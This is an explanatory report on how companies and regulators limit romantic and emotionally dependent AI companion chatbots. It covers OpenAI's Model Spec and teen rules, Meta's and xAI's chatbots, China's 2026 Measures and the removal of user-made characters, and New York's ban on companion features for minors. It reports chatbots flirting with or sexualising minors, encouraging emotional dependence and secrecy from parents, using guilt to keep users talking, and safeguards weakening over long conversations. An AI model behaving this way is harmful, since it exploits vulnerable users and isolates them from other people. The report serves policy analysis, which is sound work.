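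OpenAI's rules on companionship depend largely on who initiates it. ChatGPT may not start flirting or become too familiar, and it may not enter into any relationship that weakens the user's desire for human company. In OpenAI's example of a user who feels lonely one evening, a good reply offers to talk and asks what would help, while a bad reply calls the user special and says ChatGPT wishes it could hold them. Daniel, the devoted partner described earlier, would answer roughly as in the bad reply.

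OpenAI ranks its rules by who can change them. The rule about human relationships has the highest rank, "root", so neither users nor app developers can override it. The instruction not to pretend to be human or to have feelings has only "user" rank, so a user can explicitly ask for something else. An adult can therefore apparently have a companion chatbot that professes love, as long as it doesn't try to replace everyone else in the user's life. The erotica rule has "system" rank, so OpenAI can vary it, for instance by age.

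OpenAI has gradually tightened its rules for teenagers. In October, OpenAI (2025) listed "reducing" sexual, romantic or violent role play as a feature of ChatGPT for under-18s. That December, it announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Fox News reported that these principles require the models to avoid immersive romantic role play, first-person intimacy, and violent or sexual role play even when it is not graphic. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* adds that the ban on first-person romance applies even when the purpose is fictional, historical or educational.

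In August 2026 OpenAI extended its limits beyond role play. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should avoid using romantic language with teenagers, encouraging them to depend on it emotionally, or suggesting that it is conscious or has feelings. This change is the most relevant to dependence, because a chatbot can become someone's only confidant without playing a romantic partner.

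In mid-October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. The *Model Spec* published two weeks later mentioned only that the company was exploring a "grown-up mode". The launch slipped into 2026, and in March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. An adult mode would have made errors in age assurance more serious, since a 14-year-old who passed as an adult would have got explicit scenes instead of the suggestive ones he gets now.

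### Meta's guidelines and xAI's Ani

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The document, which Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved, contained the permission for "romantic or sensual" chat with children that Knox and colleagues mention. According to Reuters, a chatbot could praise a child's looks but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and deleted them after Reuters asked about them.

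Later that month Meta went beyond deleting the passage and announced that it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and would let teenagers use only some of its characters. In October it promised parents a switch to turn off one-to-one chats with characters. In January 2026 it announced a restriction close to Character.AI's ban: it would suspend teenagers' access to all its AI characters until a new version was ready, while leaving its ordinary assistant open to them.

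It is unclear whether the suspension was still in force in late 2026. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But that trial was about social media addiction, so the settlement may not have changed anything about the characters.

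xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went in the opposite direction. In July 2025 it added an animated companion called Ani to its Grok app. Knox and colleagues describe a Grok character that pushed flirtatious, sexually explicit role play on users, at a time when the iPhone version of the app reportedly carried an age rating of 12 and over. OpenAI's rules forbid ChatGPT to flirt first, whereas xAI sold a character that did.

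### The methods and how each one fails

Training is one way to make a model follow a written rule. The *Model Spec* pairs good and bad replies to the same message. A developer can have people or another model score a chatbot's drafts by the same standard, then adjust the chatbot to make the better kind of reply more likely. The main advantage of training is that its effects extend to messages nobody foresaw. But training is imprecise, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the document. Other training can also work against the rule, as at Meta, where the developers counted needless refusals and a "preachy" tone as faults.

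A company can also put instructions before the conversation, which lets it use one model for both adults and teenagers. OpenAI can send a message with "system" rank that applies the stricter rules to a teenager's account. It can change that message in an afternoon, while retraining takes much longer. But the instruction is only part of the text that shapes the model's reply. After 300 messages in which the model, playing Daniel, has been tender, the most plausible next line is another tender one. OpenAI tells the model not to let its own earlier messages influence how it interprets higher-ranking rules. This is sensible, but the model may fail to follow that rule too. The method also fails if the company has the user's age wrong.

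Classifiers check users' messages and a chatbot's replies separately from the model that writes the replies. Older classifiers learn from labelled examples, so a new rule requires new examples. OpenAI instead trained gpt-oss-safeguard, which any developer can download, to reason from whatever written policy it receives and then label the content (*gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*). In March 2026 the company published ready-made policies for teenagers, including one on romantic or violent role play (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*). A developer can apply them during a chat to block a reply before the user sees it, or afterwards to study what went wrong.

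Romantic role play is hard to define in a policy. Suppose a policy forbids replies in which the chatbot speaks as the user's romantic partner. "Come here, love" probably breaks it, but "You'll always have me" might come from a partner, a friend or a grandmother. A developer who widens the policy to cover all expressions of devotion will also block a chatbot playing a grandmother. OpenAI warns that unclear policies lead to gaps, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering. everyone.ai, which helped with the policies, later wrote a separate one about exclusivity and overreliance, because those risks depend more on how a chatbot behaves over time than on any forbidden topic. The safeguard models also read only text, so a spoken companion needs a transcript, which loses the tone of voice, or another filter.

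Another method is to hand a sensitive conversation to a different model. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would pass some conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a slower model that reasons before it answers. That gives the model more opportunity to apply the rules and makes it less likely to continue the scene. But the switch happens only if a program detects the distress, so this method shares the weaknesses of a classifier. The switch also changes the chatbot's voice mid-conversation. Some users who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth objected when ChatGPT answered emotional messages with another model. To somebody in distress, the change could feel like a Replika companion changing the subject.

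Finally, the chatbot can step out of character. The *Model Spec* requires ChatGPT to respond to a credible risk of suicide even when the user only hints at it. In one example, a user who has lost his job and cannot pay his rent asks where to buy a rope, and a reply that just lists shops counts as a violation. In role play, a sailor in a pirate story might ask the same question. People will learn to dismiss the question if ChatGPT interrupts every such scene to ask whether they are safe, but if it waits for certainty, it will miss a user who is expressing his own suicidal thoughts through the character.

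How the chatbot steps out of character also matters. Under OpenAI's mental health guidance, ChatGPT must not change the subject or end the conversation, and should acknowledge the user's feelings and gently suggest other support. So Daniel should not suddenly disappear or turn cold. A better reply would stop the story, make clear that an AI is speaking, ask about what the user just wrote and keep discussing their answer.

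### Three borderline requests

Suppose a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT for a love scene for her school play. If two classmates will perform it, the ban on first-person romance should not apply, because ChatGPT is only writing the parts. A kiss at the end would be fine. If she then asks ChatGPT to play one of the lovers so that she can rehearse, the ban applies even though the purpose is educational. ChatGPT could still fix the stage directions or suggest how to deliver a line.

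The August 2026 rule against romantic language makes this harder. Taken literally, it would forbid the script too, though OpenAI presumably means language addressed to the teenager. A classifier needs the request as well as the finished scene to determine that the people declaring love are characters in a play. She might have better luck writing the scene herself and asking for corrections, because the general rules let ChatGPT edit sensitive user-supplied text if it adds nothing forbidden.

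The second request comes from a woman who wants to rehearse a break-up. She describes her boyfriend and asks ChatGPT to play him, so that she can practise staying calm when he pleads. The October 2025 rules do not forbid this for adults. ChatGPT may play the boyfriend as hurt, and even have him say that he cannot manage without her, because she needs to practise with a difficult reaction. It would break the spirit of the rules if it kept pleading after she had ended the exercise. If she stops and asks whether she really should leave him, ChatGPT should help her think and leave the decision to her, as the *Model Spec* recommends in a nearly identical example.

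The filters may still misclassify her. A message such as "I can't do this any more" could be a line to the boyfriend or a sign of despair, and only the earlier messages help to show which. If OpenAI's age model can't determine whether she is an adult, she gets the teenage rules by default, which bar ChatGPT from playing a boyfriend in the first person. ChatGPT could write a dialogue for her to read instead, but that is a poorer rehearsal because she needs to practise answering his objections.

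The last user asks a tutor character to say that it loves them. If the user is a teenager, the tutor should refuse, though it can still be kind and praise their work. For adults, the purpose matters more. An adult learning Italian may want to hear "ti amo" pronounced and used in a sentence, and refusing would be silly, but one who has spent every evening for months with the tutor may want the words to be true. The rule about feelings is only a default, so an adult could explicitly ask for a fictional declaration. The tutor still could not add that nobody else understands the user, because of the rule on human relationships. The company that built the tutoring app could also forbid the declaration, since its instructions outrank the user's.

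OpenAI does not draw a sharp line here in its examples. When a user confides that ChatGPT is their favourite AI, the approved reply is for ChatGPT to promise to keep the secret, say the compliment means a lot and add that it looks forward to many more conversations. OpenAI treats a reply that coolly denies caring about the compliment as a violation. A lonely user could hear affection in the approved reply, and Kirk and colleagues found in their trial that moderate warmth made people more attached than effusive warmth did.

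### Whether the limits last through a long conversation

Even a small failure rate adds up in long use. If a limit fails in a share p of replies, and each reply is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n replies is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each reply has a one in a thousand chance of being forbidden, the chance of at least one forbidden reply is about 2% over 20 replies and 63% over 1,000. The true risk in role play may be higher, because the model builds on the earlier text, so one forbidden reply makes another more likely.

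OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as conversations get longer. One likely reason is the limited context window. When a conversation grows too long, ChatGPT drops part of it, favouring the newest and most relevant messages, and the user may not know what was dropped. If a girl mentioned at the start that the scene was for school, or that she had been feeling hopeless, the model may no longer have that message.

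No independent group appears to have tested whether OpenAI's or Meta's limits on romance still work after hundreds of messages. The evidence cited in court is much more limited. A complaint against OpenAI described by the Daily Herald refers to Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who posed as a teenage girl and told a chatbot that she was hearing voices and thinking of going out into the woods. It replied that a trip for just the two of them sounded like fun. This one exchange shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often it happens or whether ChatGPT would have answered the same way.

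OpenAI has begun to publish its own tests of how its models behave with under-18s, and lists self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content as the areas covered. It does not list romantic language or emotional dependence, although the August rules cover both and they are the behaviours most likely to develop slowly. In a useful outside test, simulated teenagers would talk to ChatGPT every day for several weeks, confide in it, and occasionally ask for a little more affection. The testers would record the first reply that broke a rule and whether the model went back to following the rules afterwards.

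### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust and then abused that trust, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the chatbot of "pretending to be their fake friend". The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the alleged harms. Much of what the states allege, such as dangerous medical advice and help with planning attacks, has little to do with companionship.

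Arizona's claim is the most specific. Levy reports that the state accuses ChatGPT of encouraging teenagers to share personal information with it and, at times, of discouraging them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. If this is true, ChatGPT has the same fault as Daniel, who accepts that he is the only one the user can tell, even though nobody had cast ChatGPT as a lover. It would also break OpenAI's rules, which require ChatGPT to support users' ties with other people. Florida had gone further in an earlier suit, in June, arguing that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" (Shanley, in *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*).

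OpenAI responds that it already has protections for teenagers, that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenage users average under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures make it unlikely that the typical teenager treats ChatGPT as a companion, but they don't rule out that a few do, because the average could be that low even if a small group spent hours a day on it.

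The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which forbids a company to sell a dangerous product and mislead the public about it. Garcia's suit against Character.AI, by contrast, depended largely on whether the app was a defective product. Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's output is protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that it has added safeguards over the past year. The speech argument may be weaker here because the states can cite OpenAI's public statements as well as the chatbot's output.

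Either side could therefore use the company's published rules as evidence. OpenAI can show that it forbade the behaviour and publicly admitted that its models did not always comply. The states can answer that a parent who reads that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers will not look for that admission in the *Model Spec*. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered changes to how ChatGPT works, so a judge could decide how friendly it may be.

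## China's 2026 rules and the removal of user-made characters

While American states took OpenAI to court, China set limits by regulation, and some of those limits protect adults too. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. Between 30 June and 15 July, three of the country's largest chatbot apps shut down user-made characters, although the Measures let adults have them.

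### What the Measures require

The Measures apply to services for the Chinese public that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and manner of speaking to provide "sustained emotional interaction". The law firm City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), lists the exemptions: customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research. These services are exempt only if they don't involve sustained emotional interaction. A homework helper that remembers a pupil's worries and asks about them every evening could lose its exemption. The Measures don't define how often or how intimately a chatbot must talk to a user before the interaction counts as sustained.

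Article 8 bars providers from generating pornography for anyone, so a Chinese company could not let adults opt in to erotic role play of the kind Replika restored for its users. It also bars providers from encouraging self-harm or using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.

The same article covers dependence, but English versions of that clause differ. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the forbidden conduct as over-catering to users, inducing dependence or addiction, "and" damaging their real relationships. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats induced dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives. Suppose Daniel, the devoted partner described earlier, tells a woman every night that she will always have him, and she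 comes to rely on him but still sees her friends. He may be legal under the first version but probably isn't under the second.

Article 10, on service design, requires providers to be able to warn users about excessive dependence, guide them on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health. Providers may not make it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Few companies would put such a goal in writing, so a regulator would have to infer it from how the company trains its model. It is unclear whether rewarding replies that keep people talking, as Chai did, would be enough to establish that goal.

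The more concrete duties include making clear to users that they are talking to an AI, and repeating this prominently, for example in a pop-up, if they show signs of excessive dependence. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind users to watch the time. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes this reminder as a measure for over-reliant users, but the text of the rules applies it to everybody. The reminder is weak because users can dismiss it and keep talking, and someone who opens the app ten times a day for half an hour may never see it. Providers must also stop the service when a user asks to leave, and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This duty probably matters more than the reminder, and it would cover the guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found on popular companion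 apps.

The strictest rules protect minors. Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner, a virtual relative or any other virtual intimate relationship, even with a parent's permission. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use other human-like services, but older minors do not. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a minor mode, with time limits and periodic reminders of reality. They must also let parents receive risk alerts, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

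A provider must also assess the safety of its service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a human-like service or adds a related feature. It must do this again after a major technical change, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check for the assessment before listing an app, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Just Security points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, which would show up only indirectly, for instance in figures on how long people use the service.

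If no other law sets a penalty, regulators can order a provider to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for refusing to correct a violation or for committing a serious one. The maximum fine rises to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. These fines are trivial for a large technology company, so the order to stop the service is the more serious penalty.

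### What changed from the draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft on 27 December 2025 and invited comments until 25 January. The draft covered any human-like AI that interacts emotionally with people. In February, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the draft's impact would depend heavily on whether this meant only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version narrowed the scope by adding the word "sustained" and a list of exemptions.

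| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final Measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent needed under 14 for other human-like services |
| Older users | No characters that imitate their relatives or other people close to them | Guidance on healthy use and clear risk warnings |
| A user who announces a suicide attempt | A human takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider gives help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
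| Chat records | Users can delete them | Users can copy or delete them |
| Training on users' chats | Only with separate consent | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None specified | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The final version is stricter about children and more lenient about most other things. The draft would have barred a company from letting a 75-year-old widow talk to an imitation of her husband. The final version allows it if the company warns her of the risks. The draft's requirement for human takeover might have saved lives, but companies would have needed trained staff on duty at all hours, and those staff would have read very private conversations.

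### How the characters disappeared

Chinese apps call user-made characters "agents", a word they also use for tools that search or write documents. On Doubao, an app from TikTok's owner ByteDance, users could give an agent a name, a role and a voice, including a clone of their own voice (Feng, 2026, *拟人化互动服务之变*). Many people used agents as tutors or assistants, and others as lovers, confidants or imitations of the dead.

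Tencent's Yuanbao closed its agent feature first. In June, its users noticed that popular characters had disappeared, including Xiangliu from the drama *Lost You Forever*, according to the Southern Metropolis Daily, a Chinese newspaper. On 3 July, Doubao announced the closure of its own agent feature, and Alibaba's Qwen followed a day later.

| App | Closure | What happened to the chats |
|---|---|---|
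| Yuanbao | 30 June | Tencent told users to save them to their own devices beforehand |
| Qwen | 10 July for human-like and user-made agents, 15 July for all others | Users could export them before the closure but not open them afterwards |
| Doubao | 15 July | Users could read and export them until 15 October |

NetEase Cloud Music also shut its companion app Miaoshi on 14 July and called this a normal business adjustment. Doubao's notice likewise attributed the closure to a "product function adjustment" and did not mention the Measures.

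An updated version of the Qwen app let users export their conversations and view the settings of characters they had made, according to Wang (2026) in *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能*. They had little time to do so, because human-like characters were due to close six days after the notice. The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* instead reports that Qwen gave users no time to save their data.

Article 16 of the Measures requires providers to let users copy their chat records, contrary to The Next Web's report that users have no right to take their data with them. It doesn't require a convenient format, though, and Huxiu's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026) describes users with tens of thousands of messages who had to back them up by hand. Article 16 also doesn't require companies to transfer a character's memory to another app, so users had to rebuild their companions themselves.

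Nobody outside the companies knows how many people lost a companion. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May and Qwen had 167 million, but neither company has published how many of them had one. Just Security writes of "millions of users" who had built relationships with these characters, which is plausible but unconfirmed. If one Doubao user in 100 had a companion, 3.8 million people lost one; if one in 1,000 did, the number is 380,000. The only related figure is ByteDance's 2024 statement that users had made more than 8 million agents on Doubao. The number of people with companions can't be worked out from that, because one person can make several agents, many people can talk to the same one, and many agents were never companions.

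### Maoxiang and the smaller apps

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate app for role play with AI characters. They could make a new character there, but it would not remember them. Maoxiang is also much smaller than Doubao. It had about 3.9 million monthly users in June, down from a peak above 6 million, according to The Next Web, so even a small share of Doubao's users would have outnumbered its existing users.

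Maoxiang's minor mode leaves only four characters, all for schoolwork, according to a Beijing Daily investigation that Just Security cites. Two teach physics and English, one tutors in classical Chinese and one helps with homework. This goes well beyond the ban on virtual partners and relatives, since it also removes the detectives, heroes and friends that a teenager could legally talk to. Teenagers on Character.AI kept more, because they could still put their favourite characters into Stories.

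But a teenager may never enter the minor mode. Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the Measures took effect, says only that the app "may" require age verification. The mode turns on if users identify themselves as minors, or if they or their guardians choose it. China's national identity numbers should make age checks easier than in the United States, but a child can still register with an adult's number. The policy describes a weaker system than article 14 seems to require, though the app's actual checks could be stricter than its policy.

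According to Sixth Tone, other companion apps reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began requiring identity checks. Zhumengdao, which Shanghai's regulator had summoned in 2025 over content harmful to minors, now makes adult users verify their identity. MoMood suspended its service in May to make changes. When Feng's newspaper tested MoMood in July, under-18s had to enter a guardian's details and could choose only English practice or advice on managing emotions.

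Some apps changed much less. On and after 15 July, the newspaper's reporters found that Miaowu Xiaoshouji had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including a 16-year-old girl, and a plot about dating one's younger sister. A user who moved from Doubao to an app like this would have left a well-known company for one with worse safeguards.

### Grief, protest and relief

Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she told the Associated Press (Fu, 2026, *'I still miss him'*). Huxiu describes a bullied student, about to enter her last year of high school, who had talked for more than 200 days to a character she made and found comfort in it that she had not found among people.

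China Newsweek's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) describes Yang Shuming, whose boyfriend died in a car accident in late June. She made a chatbot character of him by cloning his voice and entering his personality, his life story and their shared memories. Its answers were rather formulaic, but they were enough for her. Four days after she finished it, she learned that it would disappear, and she felt she had lost him again. The shutdown left her no time to find out whether the chatbot would help her grieve or keep her from grieving, and no study can settle that question.

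One user, Wu Han, began losing her character earlier. She had been talking since October 2024 to a "gentle elder sister" she had made. In April 2026 the character turned colder and refused to hug her, saying she was too young. Wu suspected that the platform had quietly begun to adjust its characters, which would resemble, on a smaller scale, what happened to Replika's users in 2023.

Some users uninstalled the apps in protest. Others uploaded their old chats to different apps, trying to recreate their partners, and a social media campaign urged people to call the authorities and the companies. Lv (2026) reports in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* that critics asked why the companies had not checked identities or charged for access instead if the aim was to protect minors.

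According to Just Security, some parents were relieved because they had worried about how much their small children used AI companions. A Chinese research centre surveyed more than 8,500 minors in 2025, and over 20% said they would rather talk only to AI than to people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). These answers don't show that the minors had given up their friends, but they do suggest that the attraction is common.

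Many Chinese suspect that the rules are meant to raise the birth rate. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told Fu that the authorities ban any app that absorbs women so much that they don't have children. China's government does want more births, but no evidence has come to light that this motivated the rules. The regulator's stated reasons are risks to minors, information security, people's lives and ethics. The text of the Measures also fits the theory badly, since it bans virtual partners only for minors, and it was the companies that removed them for adults.

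### Why the companies removed more than they had to

The usual explanation is that vague rules frightened large companies into overreacting. They certainly went further than the Measures required. ByteDance still lets adults make companions on Maoxiang, so it evidently considers them legal. Qwen closed all its agents, including kinds that the Measures exempt. Huang Wenhong, of the China Center for Information Industry Development, told Science and Technology Daily that the rules were guardrails for human-like services and did not block custom agents.

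The rules are also vague. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Feng that they set no numerical threshold for inducing addiction, or for when a user's distress requires a human to step in. Under the Measures, supervision is to be lighter or stricter depending on the type of service, but the government had not published the standards when the companies announced the closures. On the day the Measures took effect, an official at China's electronics standards institute still described such standards as a next step (Guo, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*).

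The rules' vagueness can't fully explain the removals, because smaller companies faced the same rules and stayed open. One company that makes AI companions told the Southern Metropolis Daily that it planned no major changes beyond further compliance work. Doubao and Qwen had more to check and more to lose.

Zhang thinks the companies worried about tools that gradually become companions. A user can befriend a writing assistant, and there were too many agents to inspect one by one, so the companies closed access to them to be safe. Reading the descriptions would have been manageable, since 8 million of them at one minute each would take about 67 people working for a year. But a description doesn't reveal what an agent will become after three months of conversation. To find that out, a company has to monitor the chats, and it would still have to do so if "sustained" were defined more clearly.

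The possible loss was also much greater for a general assistant. Regulators can order a provider to suspend new registrations or related services, and such an order might have affected Doubao, which has hundreds of millions of users. If regulators penalize Maoxiang, Doubao can keep operating. A compliance researcher quoted by the Southern Metropolis Daily called the separation a way of isolating risk, and lawyers gave Huxiu a similar account.

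ByteDance and Alibaba probably found it easier to remove user-made characters because the feature earned little and could cause serious trouble. Huxiu reports that users who want role play or comfort without pornography are reluctant to pay, and that at most about 30% of them come back the next day. Voice and images also make each conversation much more expensive to run.

Another explanation is that the large companies had not finished the new safety assessments in time, according to someone who works in AI content safety and spoke to the Southern Metropolis Daily. If that was the main reason, the characters should return once the assessments are done, but Doubao's decision to delete the data after three months makes a planned return seem unlikely. Vague rules probably pushed the companies towards closing the feature, though the apps' size and the feature's low value better explain why the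 largest apps closed it and others did not.

### Enforcement after July

On 26 June, before the Measures took effect, Shanghai's internet regulator announced that it had removed more than 14,000 agents as part of a wider campaign against misuse of AI. According to Yangcheng Evening News's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026), the removed agents included some for digitally undressing people and for gambling, so the figure is not a count of forbidden companions.

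On 20 July the national regulator publicised a four-month campaign to protect minors online. Its targets include AI software with "bad personas" that produce suggestive or vulgar content, the Southern Metropolis Daily reported. The campaign also includes checks on whether children can leave minor modes too easily. These concerns about content and access are old, and such problems are easier to inspect for than over-catering or induced dependence, the newest part of the Measures.

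It is unclear whether regulators have since fined anyone under the Measures, or whether Doubao, Qwen or Yuanbao has brought user-made characters back. People still confide in chatbots. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (November 2026) describes a 27-year-old office worker in Beijing who became dependent on one and felt anxious when she couldn't use it. Another 27-year-old, a chemist waiting to hear from a journal, sent a chatbot a crying emoji and asked for a hug. Neither account mentions a custom character, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues also suggests that people can grow to rely on a chatbot without one.

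## New York's ban on companion features for minors

China's Measures bar minors from having virtual partners or relatives, whereas New York's new law controls what a chatbot may write to a child in a single reply. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, bill S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies have about nine weeks to comply.

State senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the bill, and Attorney General Letitia James, who will enforce it, helped write it. The Assembly passed it unanimously on 5 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Hochul cited the case of Adam Raine, a California boy who talked to ChatGPT before taking his own life at 16, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*.

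The final text of the law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to any generative AI that people write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It therefore covers general assistants such as ChatGPT and most homework helpers, as well as companion apps such as Replika. China's Measures are narrower and apply only to services that provide sustained emotional interaction.

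### The twelve features

The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". They are grouped here by subject.

| Subject | What a chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions |
| Hiding that it is a machine | Mislead minors about being mechanical and without feelings |
| Relationships | State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure |
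| Opinions and appeals | Present a reply as its own opinion or as an emotional appeal, even if the user asks for one |
| Flattery | Flatter the user or be sycophantic |
| The user's feelings | Bring up the user's emotions beyond directly answering what the user wrote |
| Memory | Use health details or other personal matters that the user mentioned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session |
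| Self-harm, disordered eating, drink and drugs | Endorse, promote or facilitate them |
| Secrecy and isolation | Encourage the user to hide the chats, withdraw from people or avoid help from professionals or suitable adults |
| Sex | Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct |
| Engagement | Put keeping the user engaged above its own safety rules |
| Later additions | Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general specifies |

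The law makes no exception for role play that the user requests. Daniel, the devoted partner described earlier, could therefore say very little to a 15-year-old in New York. "Come here, love" implies a relationship, "I've been waiting for you all evening" suggests a person with feelings, and his question about last Tuesday uses something the user told him in an earlier session. "That sounds exhausting. Tell me everything" is probably legal, because it responds to what the user has just written.

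An earlier New York law took effect in November 2025. It defines an AI companion as a system that keeps information from past conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and carries on a dialogue about personal matters, according to *Nationwide Wave Ahead* by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. The new law forbids unprompted questions about feelings and most uses of remembered personal information. A chatbot that fits the 2025 definition can therefore hardly serve minors legally, even though the new law doesn't ban companions by name.

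The final ban on harmful content does not cover replies that promote "substantial physical harm to others", although one of the complaints against Character.AI concerns a companion that allegedly suggested a 17-year-old kill his parents. The first draft in January, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), included such replies in the ban.

### Why an unchecked adult gets the children's version

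A company may offer the twelve features to someone in New York only if it does not know the user to be a minor and has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not one. Suppose a 40-year-old in Brooklyn opens a chatbot and skips the age check. The company has to give her the restricted version, even though it does not know her to be a minor. Entering her date of birth would not change this, because the law's interim rules let a company take users' word about their age only if they say they are under 18.

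The Business Council, which represents New York employers, argues in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that the bill contradicts itself. The memo, written in May about an earlier draft, objects that the bill defines a covered minor by the company's "actual knowledge" but still makes the company check everyone. The two provisions can work together, though. If a 15-year-old gets past a proper check, the company is probably not liable, because it doesn't know that he is a minor and has done what the law requires. It would not have this protection if it never checked.

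Until the state's detailed regulations on age checks take effect, a company must offer more than one way to check age. At least one must either work without a government identity document or keep the user anonymous to the company. The method must be reasonably hard to get around, and the company must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires it to keep it. Some adults will fail the check, as some did on Character.AI. OpenAI already applies its teenage rules when it can't determine a user's age. New York is making this kind of default compulsory and extending it to a much longer list of behaviours.

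### Exemptions, penalties and new features

Three kinds of chatbot are exempt:

- customer service bots;
- tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance;
- systems that a business uses internally.

Customer service bots and assistance tools are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics. A coding assistant that will also talk about a break-up is therefore not exempt, unlike a bank's chatbot that can discuss only accounts. The law has no exemption for education, games or fiction. Popular AI (2026) points out in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that an open-ended tutor is not automatically exempt just because a pupil uses it for homework.

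Only the attorney general can sue under the law. She can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, the return of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm that a company trained on it. The January draft would also have let injured users sue. If a chatbot had encouraged a user to do something harmful, a court would have presumed that it contributed to the injury unless the company showed otherwise. Families will still have to rely on other claims, such as the product liability claims in Garcia's suit against Character.AI.

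The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. The clauses apply to features that produce a forbidden reply "at any point" in a conversation, so each forbidden reply might count separately. If a company sent a million replies a day to minors in New York and one in 10,000 broke a rule, that would be 100 violations a day by that count, with a maximum daily penalty of $2.5 million. A court would be unlikely to impose that much for occasional compliments, but a company's lawyers have to consider it.

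The attorney general may extend the ban to other features that simulate companionship or a relationship, or that deceive minors. This lets the state respond to new designs without another vote, for instance if companies replace "I missed you" with an avatar that looks sad. The Business Council objects that companies would have to comply with rules that keep changing. She could not use this power to ban violent stories, because any feature she adds has to involve companionship or deception.

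### Five replies under the law

The following replies are invented. Suppose that each comes from an open-ended chatbot with no exemption and that the user is a minor.

**A history tutoring chatbot may break the law by saying, "I am Abraham Lincoln, and I have always hated slavery."** The January draft would have covered this reply, because it barred a chatbot from suggesting that it was any real or fictional character. The final version covers only characters who are human, alive or capable of human emotions, but Lincoln was human, so the reply may still break the rule. The law doesn't define "suggesting". A pupil who asked for the performance has not been misled, so the reply would break this rule only if playing a part counts as suggesting. The remark about slavery could also count as a personal opinion, even though the opinion is Lincoln's. A tutor that says "as your teacher" may be claiming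 a professional relationship or the role of an authority figure. A cautious company would have the tutor discuss Lincoln in the third person and quote his letters.

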